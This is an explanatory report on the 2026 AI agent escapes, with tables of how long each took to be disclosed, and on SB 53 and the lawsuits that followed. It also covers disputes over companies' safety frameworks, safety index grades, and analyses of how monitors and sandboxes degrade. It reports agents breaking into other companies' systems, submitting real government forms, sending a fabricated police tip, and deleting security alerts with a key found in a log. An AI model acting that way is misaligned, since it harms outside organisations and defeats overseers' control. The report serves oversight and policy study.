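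### How long did the other escapes take to come out?

A reporting deadline controls only part of the delay:

time to disclosure = time to discover the event + time to report it

In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* calls the whole delay a two-month gap. A deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have shortened it by six days, while better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months.

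| Developer and event | When it happened | When the developer found out | When others learned | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 8 to 10 days for OpenAI |
| OpenAI, German developers' wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | Early September, through outside researchers | About two months after it ended |
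| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | About a month before telling the government | The public knew by late September | 84 days to the government |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July | Up to about four months |
| Anthropic, a fourth organisation | January | August | 9 September | About eight months |
| Anthropic, US visa forms | May and August | Unclear | October | Two to five months |
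| Anthropic, Philadelphia police website | July | 28 September | Police told on 7 October | More than two months |
| Meta, outside organisations' systems | Unclear | Unclear | By 9 September | Unclear |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | September | About four months |

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox. AI Central, a commentary newsletter, gives the delay as 84 days. The figures can both be right if the 84 days count from the breach rather than its discovery. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

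Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's first three break-ins happened in tests dating back to April. In the visa case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer counts 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

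Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google confirmed this only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta put the delay at nearly two months, presumably counting from when Google learned of the break-ins. Tests by other organisations create a gap in SB 53. The act requires developers to report critical incidents involving their models, which seems to include those in outside tests, but the duty starts only on the day the developer discovers the incident. An outside laboratory that is not itself a frontier developer has no duty to report, and could delay the developer's report by staying silent.

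Outsiders also discovered the agent activity on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems and used the site as a noticeboard. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the case before the researchers exposed it.

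No AI law appears to have required any of the public disclosures in the table. OpenAI's reports to the Commission about the Hugging Face and German wiki incidents are the most likely to have been compulsory, though lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face report was. The AI Act did not require OpenAI to tell the public as well. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires a hacked company to tell the people affected.

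### Proposals for a wider definition

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, two years after opposing SB 1047. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting, so legislators would have to add a duty to tell the state what developers find.

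As a definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI's wording would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the use of a public wiki as a noticeboard, or the visa forms, where no one has reported that the model bypassed security controls. It would also miss the invented research model, which never touched another company's systems. OpenAI's proposal is therefore aimed at the kind of failure that had just embarrassed the company, and would not cover the corruption of safety research, which Anthropic puts first among its eight pathways to catastrophe.

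Governor Gavin Newsom went further on 18 September. He ordered state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, recommends wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. The recommendations are not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and legislators cannot propose bills based on them until they return on 7 December.

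A 48-hour deadline alone would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because the state did not think the event was reportable. For events that do qualify, a shorter deadline means companies will report before they understand what happened. SB 53 already allows for this, since a developer can file a short first report and amend it.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. Two of its other recommendations address problems that a new definition would not fix. Developers would have to make their agents easier to identify, which would have helped Hugging Face work out who was attacking it. They would also have to preserve specified data so that investigators could still examine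 it months later.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that all these rules concentrate on the largest developers. They point to an experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. A frontier developer's incident reports would not cover a worm built on somebody else's smaller model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with less powerful models.

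### Would near misses flood the agency?

The main practical objection to wider reporting is that Cal OES would receive more reports than it could read. A spokesperson for the agency came close to this argument, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". AI Central adds that the incidents look much less alarming when considered individually. For example, a spam filter caught the murder tip before anyone read it.

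How many reports would arrive depends on what counts as a near miss. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding, GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73 serious flags in 54,218 tasks. If a developer's agents did 10 million such tasks a month and it had to report every flag at that level, it would file

10,000,000 × 73 / 54,218 ≈ 13,500 reports a month

One developer could file about 450 reports a day, and Cal OES must review every one. Most would concern incidents like an agent deleting the wrong virtual machine.

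A rule limited to unauthorised entry into someone else's systems would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic found four serious break-ins when it searched its transcripts, and any agency could handle four reports. The state would also have learned from them that one configuration error could connect a supposedly isolated model to the internet, and other developers could then have checked for that error in their own tests.

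Attempted escapes fall between these extremes. Large developers already send Cal OES periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, and the state could ask them to include the number of attempted escapes. It could then require separate reports only when a model gets out or disables its monitoring. But these counts, like test results, would mean little without some measure of how many attempts the monitors miss.

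Companies also need a reason to report events that make them look bad. GovAI proposes trialling safe harbours, which would give a company some legal protection if it reported early and candidly. The state would have to limit that protection carefully, or a company could use a prompt report to escape responsibility for a test it should never have run. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices California must make as it implements SB 53.

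California has apparently published no figures on the incident reports it has received. The reports are exempt from its public records law, and the first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. If Cal OES interprets the threshold as it did in August, that summary could show no reportable escapes for a year in which models from four developers entered other organisations' systems.

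## What happens when a company is accused of breaking its own safeguards?

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 changed this by requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). California can now penalise a developer for breaking the commitments in its framework, though the state does not choose those commitments.

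A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, makes a banned false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to publish or send a required document. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), so a company attacked by an escaped model cannot seek it. The act has no rule for counting violations. A developer that ran a model for 60 days without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation or 60, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $60 million.

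The good-faith defence covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its own framework would still have broken it, although a court could treat the violation as less severe.

Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier version would also have required, starting in 2030, outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to the California State Assembly. The final act does not require these audits.

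A company may also change its promises, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Whether a company broke its framework therefore depends on what it had promised at the time.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had passed all of OpenAI's three hacking benchmarks, so the company could not rule it out and treated the model as High as a precaution.

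Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its *Preparedness Framework* and therefore the law. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

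| | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When misalignment safeguards are due | When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, before large-scale internal deployment | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Reason for the rule | A model that hacks well and works alone for long periods might get past its sandbox or monitors | Hacking skill could help a model that is inclined to escape or sabotage research, if it can also act alone for long periods |

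The Midas Project's reading fits the rule better, because only one condition triggers it. OpenAI also knew how to write a combined condition, since elsewhere in the framework it listed as a possible response a rule for models that are both autonomous over long periods and High in any tracked category.

OpenAI's reading fits the reason given for the rule, which mentions both abilities, but a reason does not normally add a condition to a rule. A speed limit set to protect schoolchildren still applies on Sundays unless the sign says otherwise. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reached the same conclusion about the framework, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

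Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that the proxies had not shown it and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI had therefore taken its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to assume the model lacked it, although when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, it had assumed the ability was there.

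The card contains evidence both for and against the model's autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's own exercises, security alerts prevented the model from finishing, so it used a key it found in a log to delete them and then completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying. But in Irregular, a security company's, test of planning multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges. Apollo Research found that it seldom deceived anyone covertly, though it was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it. This evidence leaves the model's autonomy in doubt, which is a poor basis for leaving out a safeguard meant for autonomous models.

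If OpenAI's reading was wrong and the safeguards were required, it had effectively conceded that it lacked them. It had monitored its internal models for five months, but only by reviewing actions they had already taken. It wrote in the card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report".

If the note in the card changed the framework, the 30-day rule gave OpenAI until 7 March to publish the modified version and justify it. If the note only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI did not have to do anything more. It promised to make the condition explicit in future versions, but the April 2025 text still appears to be in force. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before it released the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because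 SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not break it or lie about it.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December it had apparently not brought a public case over the model. So no court has decided whether a company may interpret an ambiguity in its framework in its own favour.

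### Similar complaints against Google and xAI

Brittney Gallagher makes two comparable accusations on the Midas Project's behalf. A week after OpenAI's release, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had done further ones. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher infers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that users had already been using this model before it was announced. If Google did run the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence.

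The accusation against xAI is simpler. In August 2025 the company set a limit of 50% for dishonesty, as measured by the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release broke no California law. But xAI defended itself much as OpenAI later did, by reading its promise more narrowly than outsiders had.

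### Had OpenAI's models reached Critical?

A more serious case arose in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model. Several safety experts told Fortune that the models might have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

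A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had qualified, because they had worked independently for days and combined several unknown flaws. But he conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more severe flaw than those they had used, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. One successful break-in is also weak evidence that a model could attack many systems.

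The route through a new strategy fits the facts better, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But it is still unclear whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, and whether an attack by hundreds of agents shows what one model can do. The incident was strong enough evidence to require a careful answer, but not to settle the rating. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about it, but a spokesperson said the company would publish a technical report when its review was complete.

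The promised halt is also less demanding than it sounds. Calvin understood it to mean that OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before continuing, but the sentence Nolan quotes requires only that OpenAI specify the standards those safeguards must meet, which a company could do in a week.

OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, having paused some of its training in August. The rating did not settle the July dispute, because it applied to Astra and not to the models that had attacked Hugging Face. The release showed that OpenAI was willing to release a Critical model once it was satisfied with its safeguards. Outsiders had trouble checking that judgement against the framework, because OpenAI had apparently still not published the update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical.

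Events in July also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. Even if misalignment safeguards are required only for models with long-range autonomy, these models seemed to need them, because the agents had operated for days. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now".

It is uncertain whether any of this could break SB 53. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but in July she called the *Preparedness Framework* voluntary. This may be because OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is now a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. In that case, failing to halt at Critical would violate the duty to comply only if the new document also promises to halt. A false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk would be illegal whichever document it appeared in.

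### Anthropic drops its pledge

In the same month as the Codex dispute, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, when it released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It explained that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and that it could not specify the right safeguards far in advance.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave as a further reason that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

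Karnofsky's point applies well beyond Anthropic. A firm promise gives a company a reason to decide that the promise's condition has not been met. OpenAI reached that conclusion in February in its argument about autonomy. Removing the promise removes the temptation, but it also removes the rule that outsiders could have used to object.

Gallagher points out that critics had predicted the change. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors funding very expensive training runs would not accept limits on their returns.

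SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pledge. Just before the act took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the main policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On her account, the attorney general could enforce only the framework, not the main policy, which contained the detailed promises. She argues that if the company most concerned with safety responds to a binding law by promising as little as possible, other developers will do the same. Even if Anthropic had used its main policy to comply with SB 53, it could have lawfully dropped the pledge by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is more or less what it did.

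Gallagher wants a body independent of the companies to write the standards, as a private board does for American accounting. She writes that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. She also reports the opposing view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define good ones.

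Anthropic's approach was more useful to a reader than OpenAI's. Anyone who compared Anthropic's old and new policies could see what it had given up, whereas OpenAI disclosed the extra condition in a note deep in the system card, on the day it released the model. Even without the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November.

### California sues under older laws

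In October 2025, before the Hugging Face incident, Bonta allowed OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead after a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. In exchange, OpenAI made concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's office, 2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, describes the result as a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The agreement gave the state leverage over OpenAI that it did not have over other developers and that did not depend on SB 53.

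California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026. He said he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws. Around the end of the month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena about security incidents and risks involving its models (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

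On 16 November the California Attorney General sued. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisance, which is roughly conduct that unreasonably endangers or obstructs the public at large. The title page does not cite SB 53.

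Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the Midas Project's accusation. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke the framework the act required it to write. The Unfair Competition Law is different because a broken policy can help show that the company's public assurances were misleading, wherever it made them, so even a voluntary document such as the *Preparedness Framework* could matter in court.

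The older laws have another advantage for the state, because they let Bonta ask a judge to order changes, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine. He wants OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

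The smaller penalty could still add up, depending on what a court counts. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

If instead the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, it would be $2.5 billion.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these events were presumably far milder than the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo Research's team would probably class many as deviations rather than loss of control. But the number appears to have become public through the lawsuit, not through any document SB 53 requires.

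Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If he is right, the state's chief law enforcement officer had trouble getting an account of incidents the company had already counted.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. His first point has some merit, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered other organisations' systems. But that point does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards, which would be unlawful even if every competitor had done the same.

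The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. The case had apparently produced no ruling by early December. In his 22 November newsletter, the latest public statement on the case, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

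### The federal inquiry and the other states

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over the risks their products may pose to consumers. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*, citing Reuters, calls this the first official US enforcement investigation to focus on the dangers of AI agents that act on their own. The commission had apparently announced no charges by early December.

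Like Bonta, the commission relies on consumer protection law, because no federal statute requires developers to write a safety framework or follow one. It can act against a company that deceives its customers about safety, but it would have a harder case against one that made no promises about safety.

A group of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has asked OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face incident. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he had apparently not sued Anthropic by early December.

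## How much do companies disclose, and who checks it?

Courts examine a company's account of its safeguards only after something has gone wrong. Until then, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company chooses to publish, which can be hundreds of pages long. A few organisations read these documents for the public and grade the companies on them.

### Plans for a model that resists shutdown

Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that focuses on frontier AI safety practices, found that few leading companies have published a containment plan. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* explains that such a plan would describe how the company would shut down a model that resists human control. In August 2026 Guidelight scored five companies from 0 to 5 on six practices, counting only public evidence. The reported scores were:

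| Company | Overall | Published containment plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.50 | 3 |
| Google | 1.50 | 2 |
| xAI | 0.83 | 1 |
| Meta | 0.67 | 0 |

The overall scores look like averages of six whole numbers, since 2.50 is 15 points over six practices and 0.83 is 5 points. If so, Anthropic earned all 15 of its points on the other five practices, an average of 3, while OpenAI averaged 2.4 on those five. The two companies tie overall, but OpenAI discloses more about what happens when a model resists being stopped.

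Anthropic received its zero in the same month that it published its 186-page risk report, so a company can publish a great deal and still leave out a particular subject. The score doesn't establish that Anthropic has no plan, since it may keep one private for security reasons. But a company could publish who has the authority to shut a model down, how long a shutdown should take and when staff last rehearsed one, without revealing the technical steps.

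A published plan may also leave out when to alert the authorities. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that companies' frameworks take no consistent approach to escalation and that there is no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. If an escaped agent locked a port's administrators out of their systems, two developers with equally good shutdown plans might alert the authorities days apart.

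### Nine companies, seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers more companies and subjects in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best.

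The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them. It gave the reviewers absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just for beating its competitors. It didn't tell them how much weight to give each indicator.

The domain closest to rogue AI is "existential safety". It has four indicators: the company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models it uses internally, its own safety research, and its support for safety research by others. The table gives the grades for this domain and two others relevant to disclosure.

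| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers acknowledged some constructive efforts on existential safety, including Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's new loss-of-control provisions, but judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". Some argued that "detection is not prevention" and so questioned the industry's reliance on reading a model's reasoning.

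The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave no company a grade above D for existential safety. The best grade has risen by 0.3 points on a 4.3-point scale, and small differences in how strictly reviewers grade could explain that change.

The summer index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's August risk report or OpenAI's plan for safety cases during training. Including these could raise or lower the grades, because the companies disclosed more after June but the news they disclosed was worse.

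Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on a different finding, that companies had weakened earlier commitments. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to break down before governments had built a lasting replacement.

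### Silence or absence?

A low grade could mean that a company does little about a risk, or that it does a lot but publishes little. The institute admits that it has trouble telling which, because companies control what they disclose. It also cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a careless company that writes good reports could get too high a grade.

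Anthropic's B+ for information sharing in the table suggests that reviewers had plenty to read, so its D+ for existential safety probably reflects what they thought of its preparations. Mistral got low grades in both columns, so it's unclear whether its safety grade reflects poor preparations or a lack of public information. Mistral has signed the European Code, under which most of the detail goes to the AI Office and not to the public. If its models are powerful enough for those reporting duties to apply, Mistral could satisfy the regulator and still get an F from reviewers who never see what it filed.

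The information sharing score is an imperfect measure of openness, however. It depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company that published all its test results could still lose marks for declining to endorse the call.

How much silence counts against a company depends on how common it is for others to speak. Suppose that 60% of developers have a containment plan and that only those with a plan could publish one. Among the developers that publish nothing, the share with a plan is

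share with an unpublished plan / (share with an unpublished plan + share with no plan)

If 60% of developers have plans and half of those publish them, the chance that a silent developer has a plan is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%, so silence is only weak evidence that it has none. If nine in ten of those with plans publish them, the chance falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or about 13%, and a silent developer probably has no plan. Grades may therefore become more informative over time if they lead more developers with plans to publish them.

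The survey was meant to fill such gaps. It covered whistleblowing, outside testing and internal deployment, among other topics. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time xAI had not answered since the index began. A company may decline for many reasons, including legal caution, so a missing response is no easier to interpret than missing public information.

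For the safety-frameworks domain, the reviewers used indicators developed by SaferAI, which also publishes its own ratings of the frameworks. The indicators come from general risk management and cover how a company identifies risks, whether it turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce risk, and who is responsible. Precisely written frameworks score better under this method, so one that promises "safeguards as appropriate" would earn little credit even if the company's monitoring were excellent. That is reasonable for grading a framework, but readers would be mistaken to treat the result as a grade for the monitoring.

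The reviewers also graded three Chinese companies that have published no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek received an F.

The reviewers have views of their own. The institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and they include prominent machine-learning professors. One of the seven is the president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework four months before the grading. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much any one reviewer affected the result. It does publish the evidence the reviewers received on each company.

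### Who has the authority to stop a model?

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to try to map who controls what at a typical developer, rather than to grade companies. They recorded each point where the documents lacked the information they needed. They combined frameworks, system cards, risk reports and statutes into a description of a generic company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They then applied three hazard analysis methods from systems safety, which studies how accidents can arise from the way people and machines interact even when no part has failed.

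They define loss of control in a way that suits this setting, as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to a company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company could lose control of an agent that it can switch off, if it always does so too late.

The mapping produced about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Companies have written in some detail about monitoring, sandboxes, access controls and code review, and much less about who runs them. Carlucci and colleagues found four kinds of action that the public documents describe without naming anyone who carries them out:

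- deciding and updating what models may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model;
- reporting incidents.

Risk assessments and quarterly summaries are legal duties in California, and SB 53 requires frameworks to describe internal governance. But the law sets no standard for how specific that description must be, so outsiders may not learn who is responsible for the assessments and summaries.

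The documents had a similar gap on technical safeguards. A sandbox enforces only the rules it is given, and the documents did not identify who writes those rules or who checks whether they have become too loose. Because engineers review code one change at a time, they could approve a hundred small exceptions, each reasonable, without anyone noticing that the sandbox no longer confined much.

The documents also named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but no one with equivalent power to restrict it. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. In the hypothetical case of the research model that took extra computing power, an engineer who found the discrepancy on a Friday night would need to know whom to call and whether that person could stop the model without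 a meeting.

Carlucci and colleagues' finding concerns what an outsider can confirm. They do not claim that these roles are empty, and companies may have filled them without saying so. The generic company is also a composite, so a gap in it need not exist at any particular developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, names the people who decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

### When working safeguards wear out

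The other two methods deal with how controls might fail even if someone is responsible for them. One is to examine each command a person might give and work out how it could do harm, including by arriving late. Even if every component works as designed, a safety team might correctly decide to shut an agent down but lose an hour to its own approval procedure, or the warning might sit in a queue before reaching the team.

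The remaining method looks for gradual decline in ordinary work, and Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

- Pressure to be productive loosens permissions, monitoring and review together, so safeguards that were supposed to back each other up weaken at the same time.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitors remain tuned to its predecessor.
- Code written by the agent accumulates until it becomes the standard against which staff judge the agent's later code.
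- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and end up confirming the explanation instead of examining the code independently.

The growing volume of AI-written code makes the decline worse. Suppose ten people each spend six hours a day reviewing the agent's changes. They can spend half an hour on each change if the agent submits 120 a day, but only three minutes once it submits 1,200. The company could still truthfully state in its framework that a human reviews every change.

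None of this evidence shows that such decline has happened anywhere. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they analysed how companies describe their work rather than how staff do it. Other analysts might draw the map differently, and the team used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. The method for finding gradual decline also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. A scheming model would try to defeat them and could presumably exploit the same weaknesses faster.

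### A public indicator and a private record

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that a framework cannot show whether safeguards still work, because it is a fixed description. They recommend that companies periodically report operating figures, including how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how long staff take to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer handles, the quality of a sample of those reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. Current AI regulation does not generally require such figures.

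Publishing some of these indicators would help an attacker. A list of sandbox exceptions, for example, would come close to listing ways out of the sandbox. Under the proposal, public safety reports would therefore contain only redacted or combined indicators, while a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would see the complete data in confidence.

California receives only a company's own summaries of its internal-use assessments. The auditor in this proposal would receive the underlying records, which for the research model could include the computing bill as well as the log.

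The choice of public indicator would matter a great deal. Suppose staff respond to 999 alerts within 10 minutes each and leave one for 48 hours, or 2,880 minutes. The average is

(999 × 10 + 2,880) / 1,000 ≈ 13 minutes

An average of 13 minutes would reassure a reader, even though the one neglected alert might have been about the AI's escape. Publishing the longest delay alongside the average would expose the problem without telling an attacker much. Deciding in advance which figures must be published would also prevent each company from choosing whichever looks best.

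### Independence, access and publication

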